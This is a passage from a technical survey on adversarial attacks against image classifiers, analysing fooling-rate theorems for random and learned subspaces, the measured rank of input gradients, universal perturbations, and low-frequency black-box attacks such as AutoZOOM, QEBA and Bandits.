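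m_f(x) = max(f(x), 0) / ‖∇f(x)‖

This is a distance in input space. For a linear classifier it equals the boundary distance r, and for other classifiers it is the distance at which f would reach zero if it kept falling at its initial rate.

For alignment, let η(x) be the gradient direction at x, scaled to length 1, and let Π_V be the projection onto V. The subspace is (α, δ)-viable if

P(‖Π_V η(X)‖ ≥ α | f(X) > 0) ≥ 1 − δ

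Here α is the smallest acceptable alignment and δ is the share of points allowed to fall below it. If V is random, the probability is also over the draw of V. Some such condition is necessary because, if V is perpendicular to the gradient and f is convex, no movement within V brings the point closer to the boundary.

The bound given earlier for random directions implies that a random k-dimensional subspace is (√(k/d) − t, 2exp(−t²d/2))-viable for any t between 0 and √(k/d).

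### The linear case

Suppose f(x) = w·x − b, with w of length 1. The best direction inside V is again along the projection of the gradient, so the fooling rate is

FR(V; ε) = P(m_f(X) ≤ ε‖Π_V w‖ | f(X) > 0)

where ‖Π_V w‖ is the alignment of V with the gradient.

Dohmatob and colleagues work this out for Gaussian data, where every coordinate of X is independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and for a boundary through the origin (b = 0). They choose a random subspace with k = √d and a budget of ε = d^¼. The alignment is then about √(k/d) = d^(−¼), and multiplying it by the budget gives exactly 1. The attack fools every positive point within a distance of 1 of the boundary. Since w·X is a standard Gaussian variable, the share of such points is

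(Φ(1) − Φ(0)) / (1/2) ≈ 68%

where Φ is the Gaussian distribution function.

For d = 150,528, the subspace has 388 dimensions and the perturbation budget is about 20. A typical data point has a norm of √d, or about 388, so the perturbation is about 5% as long as the point. The attacker searches a subspace with only 0.26% as many dimensions as the full space and still fools two-thirds of the points.

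The 68% rate is calculated with t = 0, which leaves out chance variation in the alignment. With t = 0.01, the guaranteed rate falls to 58%, and this guarantee holds for about 99.9% of draws of V. The guarantee is conservative because the alignment of a random subspace of this size has a standard deviation of only about 0.002, so the actual rate is rarely far from 68%.

Slack is a better basis for comparison than budget here, because the example's data have a different scale from ImageNet's. The example's budget is 20, against the 4 or 5 common in ImageNet attacks. Its median positive point lies 0.67 from the boundary, which gives a slack of 29. This is between the 12.5 estimated for Inception-v3 and the 44 for ResNet-50 at a budget of 4.

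### Curved boundaries

For nonlinear classifiers, the gradient must not change too much on the way to the boundary. Dohmatob and colleagues prove two theorems, with different limits on this change. Both assume that gradients are seldom weak, meaning that for positive points, ‖∇f(X)‖ ≥ β with probability at least 1 − γ.

One theorem assumes Lipschitz gradients, which means that the gradients at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. If V is (α, δ)-viable and ε ≤ αβ/L, the fooling rate averaged over the draw of V satisfies

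E FR(V; ε) ≥ P(m_f(X) ≤ αε/2 | f(X) > 0) − δ − γ

The proof follows the attacker along a straight line:

1. From x, move a distance s against the gradient's projection onto V. Let p be the length of that projection.
2. The score falls at rate p at first, and the change in the gradient can add back at most Ls²/2. The new score is therefore at most f(x) − ps + Ls²/2.
3. This quadratic reaches zero if p² ≥ 2Lf(x), and does so at a distance of at most 2f(x)/p.
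4. If the alignment at x is at least α, then p ≥ α‖∇f(x)‖, so that distance is at most 2m_f(x)/α. The attack succeeds if this is within ε, or in other words if m_f(x) ≤ αε/2.
5. The limit on ε ensures that the quadratic does reach zero for these points, unless the gradient is weaker than β. Subtracting δ and γ accounts for points with poor alignment or weak gradients.

The factor of 2 remains even when L = 0, so for a linear classifier the theorem gives only half the reach of the exact result. A random subspace would need four times as many dimensions to make up the difference.

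The limit on ε is necessary. If the negative region is a ball and the attacker starts outside it, a subspace of fewer than d dimensions may miss the ball, and then no ε is large enough. Dohmatob and colleagues also prove that if f is convex and the alignment is at most α̃ at every positive point, the fooling rate is at most P(m_f(X) ≤ α̃ε | f(X) > 0). The lower bound for convex f is therefore loose by at most the factor of 2 when the alignment is nearly the same everywhere.

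The other theorem assumes that the gradient is nearly constant: it changes by at most θ within a distance R of any point. For ε ≤ R and α > θ/β,

E FR(V; ε) ≥ P(m_f(X) ≤ (α − θ/β)ε | f(X) > 0) − δ − γ

The proof is the same except that the curvature term is θs instead of Ls²/2. The score falls by at least (p − θ)s, so the boundary is at most f(x)/(p − θ) away. This bound has no factor of 2, and setting θ = 0 gives the linear result exactly.

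These conditions are strict for small random subspaces. In both theorems, the gradient may change by at most a fraction α of its minimum length β over the whole distance ε. With 388 random dimensions out of 150,528, that fraction is 5%. The Lipschitz condition has the same form as the curvature condition of Fawzi and colleagues. The theorem covers a point with pointwise margin m_f(x) only if (L/β)·m_f(x) is at most α²/2, which is k/(2d) for a random subspace.

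An earlier version of the paper by Dohmatob and colleagues contains a result that holds for a single direction without any alignment. If the positive points are spread evenly through a unit ball, shifting them all by ε in any fixed direction moves at least a fraction 1 − exp(−ε²d/8) of them outside the ball. For d = 150,528, a shift of 1% of the radius moves at least about 85% of the points outside. This is because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface, so a typical point is only about 1/d from the boundary. Since real classifiers withstand random noise, natural images can't be spread through their decision regions in this way.

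### Subspaces from the covariance of gradients

If the gradients of different images point in similar directions, a fixed subspace can be much better aligned with them than a random one. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the gradient direction η(X) over positive points. Its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the gradients vary most. Let s_m be the sum of the m largest eigenvalues, which can be at most 1 because every η(x) has length 1. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that for any α below √s_m, the span of the top m eigenvectors is

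(α, (1 − s_m)/(1 − α²))-viable

The proof uses the average of Z², the squared alignment of a point with this span. If a share p of the points has Z ≥ α, then Z² is at most 1 for those points and at most α² for the rest, so its average is at most p + (1 − p)α². The average is also at least s_m, so p ≥ (s_m − α²)/(1 − α²). Subtracting this from 1 gives the bound on δ.

With s_m = 0.9, for example, the alignment is at least 0.5 for all but 13% of points. With s_m = 0.1, the theorem can't guarantee useful alignment for more than 10% of points, even if the attacker has enough slack to succeed with a tiny alignment, because a tenth of the gradients could lie entirely inside the subspace while the rest are perpendicular to it. Random subspaces don't have this weakness, because their alignment is nearly the same for every image.

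The covariance matrix also leaves out the average gradient. For a linear classifier, η(x) is the same everywhere, so the covariance is zero even though a single direction gives adversarial perturbations for every point. Averaging the products ηηᵀ without subtracting the mean avoids this, and the proof also holds for that matrix.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested the idea on small networks by computing gradients at 1,000 examples, taking the top eigenvector and using it as a universal perturbation on separate test data. The largest eigenvalue was far above the others for each network, and the fooling rate rose rapidly with the budget.

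### What is proved and tested for networks

The theorems hold for any binary classifier that meets their conditions. Showing that a neural network meets them is harder, and Dohmatob and colleagues do so only for networks that training has barely changed. They leave classifiers with more than two classes to future work.

Their result for deep ReLU networks covers random features, where every layer except the last keeps its random initial weights. (A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.) The narrowest layer must have at least on the order of (log D)^(40M) units, where M is the number of layers and D is the size of the widest. For a two-layer network with equal numbers of inputs and hidden units, and a constant factor of 1, this requires more than 10²⁰⁰ of each. The result therefore describes a limit of infinite width and doesn't apply to any network in use.

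The paper also covers two-layer networks in the lazy regime, where training moves each neuron's weights only slightly from their initial values. For these networks, the pointwise margin is below some constant c, and the paper concludes that a budget of c makes the fooling rate at least 1 − δ. But its own theorem requires a budget of c/(α − θ/β), which is larger because the alignment is less than 1.

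Neither result covers the small random subspaces that black-box attacks search. The random-features result requires the alignment to stay above a constant as the dimension grows, and the lazy-regime result requires it to exceed θ/β, a ratio of constants in that setting. The alignment of a random subspace is √(k/d), which tends to zero if k grows more slowly than d. Both results can apply to a subspace shared by many gradients, if one exists.

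Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, prove that such a subspace exists for two-layer ReLU networks that do learn features. Their data come from K clusters with nearly perpendicular centers μ_j of length √d, each cluster labeled +1 or −1. They train the network by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the training loss is low enough, the weights converge toward a solution that is vulnerable to a single direction, the sum of the cluster centers multiplied by their labels:

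z ∝ y₁μ₁ + y₂μ₂ + … + y_K μ_K

If each label has a fixed share of the clusters, a vector along z of length proportional to √(d/K) flips the network's predictions on nearly all test points. The attacker subtracts it from positive points and adds it to negative ones. The direction depends only on the data distribution, so an attacker who knows the distribution can compute it without querying the network. Other networks of the same type classify these data correctly and withstand perturbations of up to √d/8, so the weakness comes from training. However, the data are unusually simple, since z already separates the two classes linearly.

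For ordinary trained networks, the evidence is only experimental. Dohmatob and colleagues ran projected gradient descent inside random subspaces on two-layer networks with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, and on LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained to tell the digits 0 and 8 apart. The measured fooling rates were always above the theoretical bound, as they were for an adversarially trained LeNet and a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

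They computed these bounds with θ = 0 and R = ∞, as if the networks were linear. The experiments therefore show that the networks were at least as vulnerable as a linear classifier with the same pointwise margins, but they don't test how much the networks' gradients change. None of the networks is ImageNet-sized, but Godfrey and colleagues found the same dependence on dimension in a ResNet-50. They also extended the linear case to other norms. Under an ℓp budget with p > 1, restricting the attack to k random dimensions has the same effect as multiplying the budget by (k/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1, but this rule holds only partly under ℓ1.

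### From existence to queries

A high fooling rate shows that V contains successful perturbations, but it doesn't show that an attacker can find them with few queries. The experiments don't show this either, because projected gradient descent uses the true gradient. The proofs, however, contain a method, because the perturbation they construct is the projection of the gradient onto V. A score-based attacker can measure this projection with k + 1 queries and then move against it until the label changes. In the Gaussian example, this takes 389 queries plus a few for the final search. If the boundary curves too much for the theorems to apply, V may still contain a successful perturbation in some other direction, but finding it may take many more queries.

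With a shared subspace, the attacker doesn't even need to probe every dimension. Suppose that V has m dimensions and contains a share s of the gradient's squared length. Then k random perpendicular directions inside V capture a share sk/m on average, and the condition for success on a linear margin becomes

k ≈ (m/s)(r/ε)²

This is the earlier formula with m/s in place of d. If 1,000 dimensions held half the squared length, an attacker with a slack of 10 would need about 20 probes instead of 1,500.

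Learning V is difficult for a black-box attacker. Dohmatob and colleagues computed it from the gradients of the attacked network, which a black-box attacker can't read. Estimating 1,000 gradients by finite differences at ImageNet size would take about 150 million queries. Since using V saves nearly 1,500 queries per image, the attacker would have to attack about 100,000 images to save as many queries as it took to learn V. Liu and colleagues instead learn a subspace from the gradients of a different network, using images that need not come from the attacked model's training distribution. This requires no queries to the attacked model, but it works only if the two networks are sensitive to similar directions.

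## Measured rank of input gradients and attacks in learned subspaces

Searching a shared subspace saves queries only if the gradients of different images point in similar directions. To test this, researchers collect one vector per image, either the gradient or the shortest adversarial perturbation, and measure how many dimensions the collection fills.

The usual tool for measuring rank is singular value decomposition, applied to a matrix whose columns are n vectors scaled to length 1. The decomposition finds perpendicular directions in input space, called singular vectors, and orders them by how much of the vectors' total squared length they capture. The squared singular values add up to n, so the sum of the m largest, divided by n, is the average share of squared length that the best m-dimensional subspace captures. One direction captures everything if all the vectors are parallel, while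 the singular values are nearly equal if the vectors are independent random directions in a very high-dimensional space.

Since n vectors span at most n dimensions, input gradients from a small sample of images look low-dimensional for any network. A sound test therefore computes the subspace from some images and evaluates it on others.

### Directions shared between images

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reports a test on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network. The singular values of a matrix of the shortest adversarial perturbations, one per image, fell quickly, while those of a matrix of random directions fell slowly. The experimenters then drew random vectors from the span of the top 100 singular vectors, with an ℓ2 length of 2,000 on the 0–255 pixel scale (7.8 on the 0–1 scale). Such a vector fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector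 of the same length from the full space and 85% for a vector optimized to fool as many images as possible.

In the paper, √d times the boundary distance is about 20,000 for most images, which makes the typical distance about 51 and the slack about 39. Under the linear model, a random vector in a 100-dimensional subspace must then have a cosine of at least 1/39 with the best direction to cross the boundary. This would happen 40% of the time if the subspace captured the whole gradient, 36% if it captured half the gradient's squared length, and 21% if it captured a tenth. The measured 38% is therefore consistent with a subspace that captures a large share of the gradient, but the rate varies too little with that share to determine it precisely. The 10% rate for fully random vectors also shows that some images lie much closer to the boundary than the typical one.

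Curvature may also contribute. According to *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017), universal perturbations for CaffeNet and for a LeNet on CIFAR-10 lie in directions where the boundary curves strongly. If so, images may share directions of curvature as well as gradient directions.

Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, ran a similar test on a small convolutional network for MNIST. They stacked perturbations from the fast gradient sign method, a white-box attack that takes one step along the signs of the gradient, into a matrix. Random vectors from the span of its top five singular vectors fooled the network on 36% of held-out images. For an adversarially trained network, the singular values fell more slowly and the fooling rate was 1.7%. Part of that drop must come from the robust network's smaller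 slack. But slack doesn't affect the singular values, so their slower decay is separate evidence that the robust network's gradients share fewer directions.

A third measurement gives actual dimensions, but for hidden layers. *Active Subspace of Neural Networks* (2019) takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs of an intermediate layer of VGG-19, trained on CIFAR-10. Capturing about 90% of the squared gradient length took 105 directions out of 8,192 at layer 4, and 84, 54 and 36 out of 16,384 at layers 5, 6 and 7. The spectrum fell off nearly exponentially in VGG-19 but not in ResNet-110. The paper suggests that ResNet-110 differs because each residual block adds its input to its output, which adds an identity matrix to the block's Jacobian and makes a low rank less likely.

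These numbers don't apply to pixel gradients. The pixel gradient is the hidden-layer gradient multiplied by the transposed Jacobian of the earlier layers, and that Jacobian changes from image to image because different ReLU units are active. Two images with the same hidden-layer gradient can therefore have quite different pixel gradients.

### Universal perturbations from singular vectors

If images share directions, the top singular vector should work as a universal perturbation, and Dohmatob and colleagues prove conditions under which it does. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, built such vectors from remarkably few images. They chose a hidden layer, stacked its Jacobians J(x) for 64 ImageNet images, and searched for the perturbation v that changes the layer's outputs most:

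maximize Σ ‖J(x)v‖_q^q over the 64 images, with ‖v‖_∞ fixed

Khrulkov and Oseledets used q = 10. Storing a full matrix of this kind for one layer of VGG-19 would take about 30 terabytes, so they used an iterative method that needs only products of the matrix with vectors. With an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale, the best vectors fooled VGG-16 on 52% of 50,000 validation images, VGG-19 on 60% and ResNet-50 on 44%. A vector computed from only 16 images still fooled VGG-19 on 56%. Vectors computed from layers near the input generally worked best, and Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that the perturbations disrupt edge detection.

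Images of the same class seem to have more gradient directions in common than images in general. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the attack in *Active Subspace of Neural Networks* fooled a four-layer network on around 100% of images when it targeted only trousers and on about 75% across all ten classes. The attack repeatedly adds the top eigenvector of the gradient covariance to the perturbation. Its ℓ2 limits of 5 to 10 are large for 784-pixel images.

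Gupta and colleagues found class-specific directions without using any images. They removed the activation functions from a trained network and replaced max-pooling with averaging, which turns the network into a single matrix with one row per class. To attack a class, they averaged the other rows, subtracted that class's row, and took the signs of the result. With an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255, these perturbations fooled five ImageNet networks on 34% to 52% of images, compared with 8% to 10% for random perturbations. The rates varied greatly between classes, and on VGG-16 they were below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37.

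All these methods need the network's weights, but their perturbations also work on other networks. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, a vector computed on VGG-19 fooled five other networks on 54% to 74% of images. An attacker with a similar network of their own can therefore fool the target network on many images with a single query each, but has to search for perturbations for the rest.

### How many perpendicular directions succeed

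An image can have many perpendicular adversarial directions even though its gradient is a single direction. On a linear margin, a direction succeeds within the budget if its cosine with the best direction is at least r/ε. The squared cosines of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so the number n of perpendicular directions that each succeed satisfies

n ≤ (ε/r)²

Directions that all make the same angle with the gradient attain the bound, up to rounding. A slack of 10 allows 100 directions. At an ℓ2 budget of 4, the boundary distances given earlier allow about 1,900 directions for a standard ResNet-50, 156 for Inception-v3 and 25 for the adversarially trained ResNet-50. These numbers could be higher if several boundaries with different rival classes are nearby.

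The smallest random subspace that contains a successful perturbation has dimension d(r/ε)², and multiplying this dimension by the maximum above gives d. Both numbers measure slack, and neither shows that gradients are low-dimensional. Even a large count doesn't make blind search easy, because 1,900 directions are a small fraction of 150,528.

Universal perturbations give some experimental support for a large count. *Universal adversarial perturbations* reports five for GoogLeNet, made by processing the same images in different orders. No two had a normalized inner product above 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned VGG-F on images that carried one of ten universal perturbations. A newly computed perturbation still fooled the network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before fine-tuning. After a second round with ten new perturbations, the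 rate was 80.0%.

### What AutoZOOM's autoencoder saves

A black-box attacker can learn a search space from unlabeled images alone. In AutoZOOM, Tu and colleagues train an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a short list of numbers and reconstructs them. The attacker keeps only the decoder D, the half that reconstructs images. The adversarial image is x + D(δ′), where x is the original image and the attack searches only over the short list δ′. Training the autoencoder does not use the attacked model, so it requires no queries. A simpler version of AutoZOOM replaces the decoder with bilinear resizing, which enlarges a small grid of numbers to full image size.

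| Dataset | Input dimension | Search dimension | Mean queries, resizing | Mean queries, autoencoder | Saving of autoencoder over resizing | Saving of autoencoder over full-dimensional search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 196 | 612 | 510 | 17% | 35–40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 192 | 624 | 259 | 58% | 35–40% |
| ImageNet | 268,203 | 3,072 | 14,229 | 13,525 | 5% | At least 93% |

These attacks are targeted, and the counts cover queries up to the first success. Tu and colleagues put the last saving at 95% or more. The table gives 93% because the full-dimensional attack reached its cap of 200,000 queries without succeeding.

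By the formula k ≈ (m/s)(r/ε)², searching fewer dimensions saves queries only if the subspace captures more than its proportional share of the gradient's squared length. If the decoder is treated as a linear map, the figures in the table imply a share of at least 17% for ImageNet, compared with 1.15% for a random subspace of the same dimension. For CIFAR-10 they imply about 10%, compared with 6.25% for a random subspace. These estimates are rough because AutoZOOM has no fixed budget and its perturbations differ in size.

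The CIFAR-10 row also implies that resizing was worse than no reduction. If the autoencoder saved 35% to 40%, the full-dimensional attack needed about 400 to 430 queries, while resizing needed 624. An 8 × 8 grid apparently misses much of the gradient for such small images, and the autoencoder recovers part of it. On ImageNet, where the grid is 32 × 32, the autoencoder needed 14,915 queries to reach the same distortion that resizing reached in 15,064, a difference of 1%. Nearly all the ImageNet saving therefore came from restricting the search to smooth perturbations, which takes no training.

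An autoencoder trained on natural images may not help an attacker much, because it learns the directions in which images vary, while the attacker needs the directions to which the classifier is sensitive. *Active Subspace of Neural Networks* illustrates the difference with the function f(x) = x₁ − x₂ − 1 on a square of data. One principal component of the data has direction (1, 1), and moving in that direction doesn't change f. The gradient of f has direction (1, −1).

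### Reduced dimension and the data manifold

In *Hard-label Manifolds*, Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2021) propose a different benefit of searching fewer dimensions. They use the common picture of natural images as a thin curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. In this picture, ordinary adversarial perturbations leave the manifold, while an adversarial image on the manifold is a natural-looking image that the classifier gets wrong. Garcia and colleagues argue that attacks in fewer dimensions stay closer to the manifold because the model's gradient leaks information about it.

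One study added AutoZOOM's resizing and autoencoder to two label-only attacks, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, and attacked 100 CIFAR-10 images with 25,000 queries each. Against robust models, it reports query savings of up to 28% for HopSkipJump and 76% for Sign-OPT with resizing. On an adversarially trained network, resizing cut HopSkipJump's average ℓ∞ distortion at 4,000 queries from 0.09 to 0.07. It had little effect on the standard network, consistent with resizing's poor result in AutoZOOM's CIFAR-10 attacks.

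Garcia and colleagues estimated the distance from the manifold with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which here compares the statistics of an Inception-v3 network's activations on the adversarial images and on their originals. The reduced attacks had lower scores on both networks. The improvement is given as up to twofold in the paper's summary, but as two orders of magnitude in its text for Sign-OPT with resizing.

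The score is weak evidence of how close the images are to the manifold. It uses an early 64-channel layer whose filters respond to edges and fine texture. Smooth perturbations disturb these features less than pixel noise does, so resizing could lower the score without bringing the images closer to the manifold.

The theoretical argument has a gap too. Garcia and colleagues calculate the mutual information between the gradient and the data for two overlapping Gaussian classes, and find that it rises as the dimension falls, given enough training data. But the dimension in this calculation is part of the learning problem and sets the spread of the classes. An attacker who searches fewer dimensions does not change the trained model or its gradient. The simpler explanation for the query savings is that the smaller space captures a larger share of the gradient.

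### Liu and colleagues on low-rank perturbations

Liu and colleagues claim most directly that adversarial perturbations are low-rank, and they use this claim to build an attack. They were inspired by LoRA, a method for fine-tuning language models that represents the change to each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices. They support the claim with a proof and with measurements, but the proof concerns a different kind of rank from the measurements.

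The proof is the earlier class-count argument that the shortest perturbation lies in the row space of the Jacobian, which has at most C dimensions for C classes. Liu and colleagues extend it to multi-step attacks by noting that the gradient at each step is also a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows.

But the Jacobian changes as the image moves, so each step has its own row space. The sum of the steps therefore isn't necessarily confined to C dimensions, and the row spaces of different images may be unrelated. The argument also holds for every differentiable classifier with C outputs, including one whose gradients point in unrelated directions at different images.

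Liu and colleagues treated each color channel of an image as a 224 × 224 matrix and calculated how much its singular values changed under two white-box attacks, using 1,000 images per setting. In their histograms, about 70% of the relative changes were close to zero for ImageNet, and about 80% for CUB-200, a set of bird photographs in 200 classes. They conclude that perturbations occupy a few dominant directions. However, a small perturbation of full rank could also leave most of an image's singular values nearly unchanged, because none of them can change by more than the largest singular value of the perturbation.

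In a more informative test, Liu and colleagues kept only the top 20% of each perturbation's singular values, and the median ℓ2 length of the attack rose from 2.27 to 2.44. Since dropping singular values can only shorten a perturbation, they presumably lengthened it again until it succeeded. If the margin is linear, the increase means the top 20% carried about 87% of the squared length. Random-matrix theory gives about 54% for a matrix of independent Gaussian noise of this size. The perturbations are therefore more regular than noise, as smooth patterns would be.

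But low matrix rank doesn't give the attacker a small subspace to search. Changing one pixel value is a perturbation of rank 1, yet such perturbations together span the whole input space. Adding two matrices of rank 45 can give a matrix of rank 90, so the matrices of rank 45 or less don't form a linear subspace. The number of queries depends on whether the perturbations of different images, each written as one long vector, lie close to the same small subspace, and the histograms don't measure this.

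Adversarial training shows the difference between the two kinds of rank. Liu and colleagues found that the changes in singular values were even closer to zero for an adversarially trained network, which by their interpretation would mean a lower rank. Gupta and colleagues found that the perturbations of different images spanned more dimensions after adversarial training. The two studies used different datasets, but their results need not conflict, because the first concerns the pattern within an image and the second concerns the directions shared between images.

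The low rank of weight gradients is a separate finding. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar, 2025) studies the derivative of the training loss with respect to the first-layer weights of a two-layer network. This derivative is a matrix with one column per hidden neuron, and the paper proves that it is close to rank two or less under its assumptions about the data. This could matter for attacks because the input gradient of such a network is a weighted sum of the neurons' weight vectors. If low-rank updates came to dominate the weights, the input gradients of all images would lie near the same few directions. The theorem doesn't show that this happens, since it describes single updates and not the accumulated weights. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (Bell, 2024) plots the spectra of weight gradients and input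 gradients separately.

### Attacks with surrogate gradients

The attack of Liu and colleagues learns from the gradients of a surrogate, a network that the attacker owns.

1. Compute the gradients of a DenseNet-121 at 9,000 images.
2. Weight each gradient with an explanation method, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to the surrogate's decision.
3. Train an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct both the plain and the weighted gradients.
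4. During the attack, draw random vectors in the compressed space, decode them to full-size images, and use these as the probes of an existing black-box attack.

The table compares the median ℓ2 length of the perturbations with and without the learned space. For a fixed number of probes on a linear margin, the length is inversely proportional to the square root of the query count, so the square of the improvement estimates the reduction in queries. The attacks in the first two rows use the classifier's scores, while the others use only its labels.

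| Attack | Target | Original length | Length with learned space | Implied query saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | CUB-200 | 11.18 | 2.73 | 17-fold |
| Bandits | ImageNet | 10.55 | 4.00 | 7-fold |
| HopSkipJump | CUB-200, ResNet-50 | 2.64 | 0.82 | 10-fold |
| HopSkipJump | ImageNet, vision transformer | 1.63 | 1.07 | 2.3-fold |
| HopSkipJump | ImageNet, EfficientNet | 2.05 | 1.40 | 2.1-fold |
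| HopSkipJump | Stanford Cars, ResNet-34 | 2.94 | 2.51 | 1.4-fold |

One direct measurement agrees with this conversion. HopSkipJump needed about 10,000 queries to reduce the CUB-200 network's accuracy to 66% at a perturbation budget of 2, but fewer than 1,000 with the learned subspace. The reduction in queries is much smaller on ImageNet.

The Bandits baseline looks weak. Its median perturbation length on ImageNet was 10.55 after up to 10,000 queries, whereas in *Prior Convictions* even NES succeeded on 65.6% of images with the same query cap and a much smaller ℓ2 budget. The networks differ, but poorly suited settings for Bandits may explain part of the 7-fold and 17-fold savings.

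Several of the paper's own experiments suggest that little of the reduction in queries comes from knowing the target's gradient directions. Liu and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, which finds the best linear subspace for the same surrogate gradients. The resulting attack did about as well as the original attack, which uses no learned subspace. They report using 9,024 components, but 9,000 gradients span at most 9,000 dimensions, so the subspace presumably included the whole span, which is 6% of the input dimensions. If the margin is linear, a subspace of this size that gives the attack no advantage must contain only about 6% of the gradient's squared length, no more than a random subspace would. Using only the top components might have worked better, since random vectors in the full span weight the least important directions as much as the most important.

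The choice of images used to learn the space also mattered less than expected for an attack that relies on features specific to the target. Against a CUB-200 network trained from scratch, HopSkipJump's median length was 1.81. It fell to 0.58 with a space learned from ImageNet images and to 0.75 with one learned from celebrity face photographs. The face space thus gave 86% of the reduction that the ImageNet space gave, even though the target classified birds. Against an adversarially trained CUB-200 network, the learned space cut the median from 2.95 to 0.88, equivalent to about an 11-fold reduction in queries.

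A general bias toward smooth patterns would explain these results. The autoencoder's decoder builds its output from a coarse grid by doubling the resolution four times, which tends to produce smooth patterns whatever images it was trained on. Liu and colleagues didn't compare the autoencoder with plain resizing, which would have separated the effect of smoothness from that of the surrogate's gradients. Training did contribute something, because weighting the gradients with explanations improved the attack further without changing the decoder's design.

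## Attacks restricted to low spatial frequencies

An attacker can restrict the search to smooth perturbations without training an autoencoder. Slowly varying patterns are the same for every network and image, so the attacker can choose a subspace of them in advance. As with any subspace of m dimensions, this saves queries only if the subspace's share s of the gradient's squared length is larger than m/d. Measured savings on ImageNet are mostly between 1.5-fold and fourfold.

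### The discrete cosine transform

The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, rewrites an image as a sum of cosine patterns. For one color channel X of n × n pixels, the coefficient of the pattern with frequency a down the image and b across it is

V(a, b) = N_a N_b Σ_i Σ_j X(i, j) cos[π(i + ½)a/n] cos[π(j + ½)b/n]

Rows, columns and frequencies are all numbered from 0 to n − 1. The factor N is √(1/n) for frequency 0 and √(2/n) for every other frequency. A pattern with frequency 0 along an axis is constant in that direction, and one with frequency a completes a/2 cycles.

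A 2 × 2 image has only four patterns. If its top row is 0.8, 0.6 and its bottom row is 0.4, 0.2, the coefficients are:

- V(0, 0) = (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 1.0, for overall brightness
- V(0, 1) = (0.8 − 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.2)/2 = 0.2, for left against right
- V(1, 0) = (0.8 + 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4, for top against bottom
- V(1, 1) = (0.8 − 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0, for the checkerboard

The squares of the four pixel values add up to 1.2, and so do the squares of the four coefficients. Because the transform preserves lengths and angles, an attacker gains from it only by dropping frequencies. Using all of them is no better than working with pixels. Keeping half the frequencies on each axis leaves only V(0, 0) here, one of the four coefficients, which accounts for 83% of the squared length.

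To build a low-frequency perturbation, the attacker chooses values for the low-frequency coefficients, sets the rest to zero and inverts the transform. Keeping a fraction f of the frequencies per axis leaves f² of the dimensions. For 3 × 224 × 224 inputs, keeping a quarter per axis leaves 3 × 56 × 56 = 9,408 dimensions (6.25% of the total), and keeping an eighth leaves 2,352.

### How much of the gradient is in the low frequencies

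Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, first added random noise of a fixed ℓ2 length to 1,000 ImageNet images and counted how often a ResNet-50's prediction changed. It changed most often with noise from about the lowest eighth of the frequencies per axis, and least often with noise from the full space. For a linear margin, a random vector from the subspace has a typical cosine of √(s/m) with the gradient, so the result suggests that the gradient is most concentrated, relative to the number of dimensions, in about the lowest eighth of the frequencies per axis.

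They then ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, a white-box method that looks for small perturbations, and discarded the high-frequency part of every gradient. The table gives their mean squared errors converted to ℓ2 lengths.

| Frequencies kept per axis | Dimensions | Success | Typical ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 2.05 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 3.23 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 4.92 |
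| 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 4.85 |

If the margin is linear, restricting an attack to a subspace that contains a share s of the gradient's squared length makes the shortest perturbation 1/√s times as long. The second row then implies that 1.6% of the dimensions contain 40% of the squared length, which would cut the number of probes 26-fold. No low-frequency attack in these experiments has come close to that reduction on ImageNet. The 40% figure is probably too high, because even the unrestricted perturbations were more than 20 times as long as the median boundary distance of 0.09 given earlier for a ResNet-50. The attack had evidently not found the shortest perturbations, so the ratio of restricted to unrestricted length is only a rough guide.

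In *QEBA*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) measured the gradient's projection onto a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions. Its length reached half the gradient's, so the subspace contained a quarter of the gradient's squared length. A random subspace would contain only a sixteenth, so the attack is predicted to need a quarter as many queries.

Their theorem leads to the same number. For a label-only estimate from q perpendicular probes, the expected alignment with the gradient is at most

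cρ√(q/m)

where ρ is the length of the projection divided by the length of the gradient, and c is between 2/π and 1. The estimate reaches this value as the probes become very short. With 100 probes, the alignment is about 0.02 in the full space and 0.04 in the subspace. Li and colleagues give 0.06 for the subspace, but their formula can't exceed 0.052. Doubling the alignment is worth a fourfold increase in probes.

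Ilyas and colleagues found similar smoothness in *Prior Convictions* without using a cosine basis. They averaged the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images over square tiles within each color channel, then measured the cosine similarity between each result and the original gradient. Averaging over tiles is a projection, so the squared similarity equals the share of the gradient's squared length that remains. For tiles w pixels wide, a gradient without spatial structure would have a similarity of about 1/w. The measured similarity stayed relatively high even for large tiles, because neighboring pixels tend to have similar derivatives. The Bandits attack uses tiles of 6 × 6 pixels, which reduces the search on Inception-v3 from 268,203 dimensions to about 7,500. Combined with a second prior, tiling lets Bandits use two to four times fewer queries than NES.

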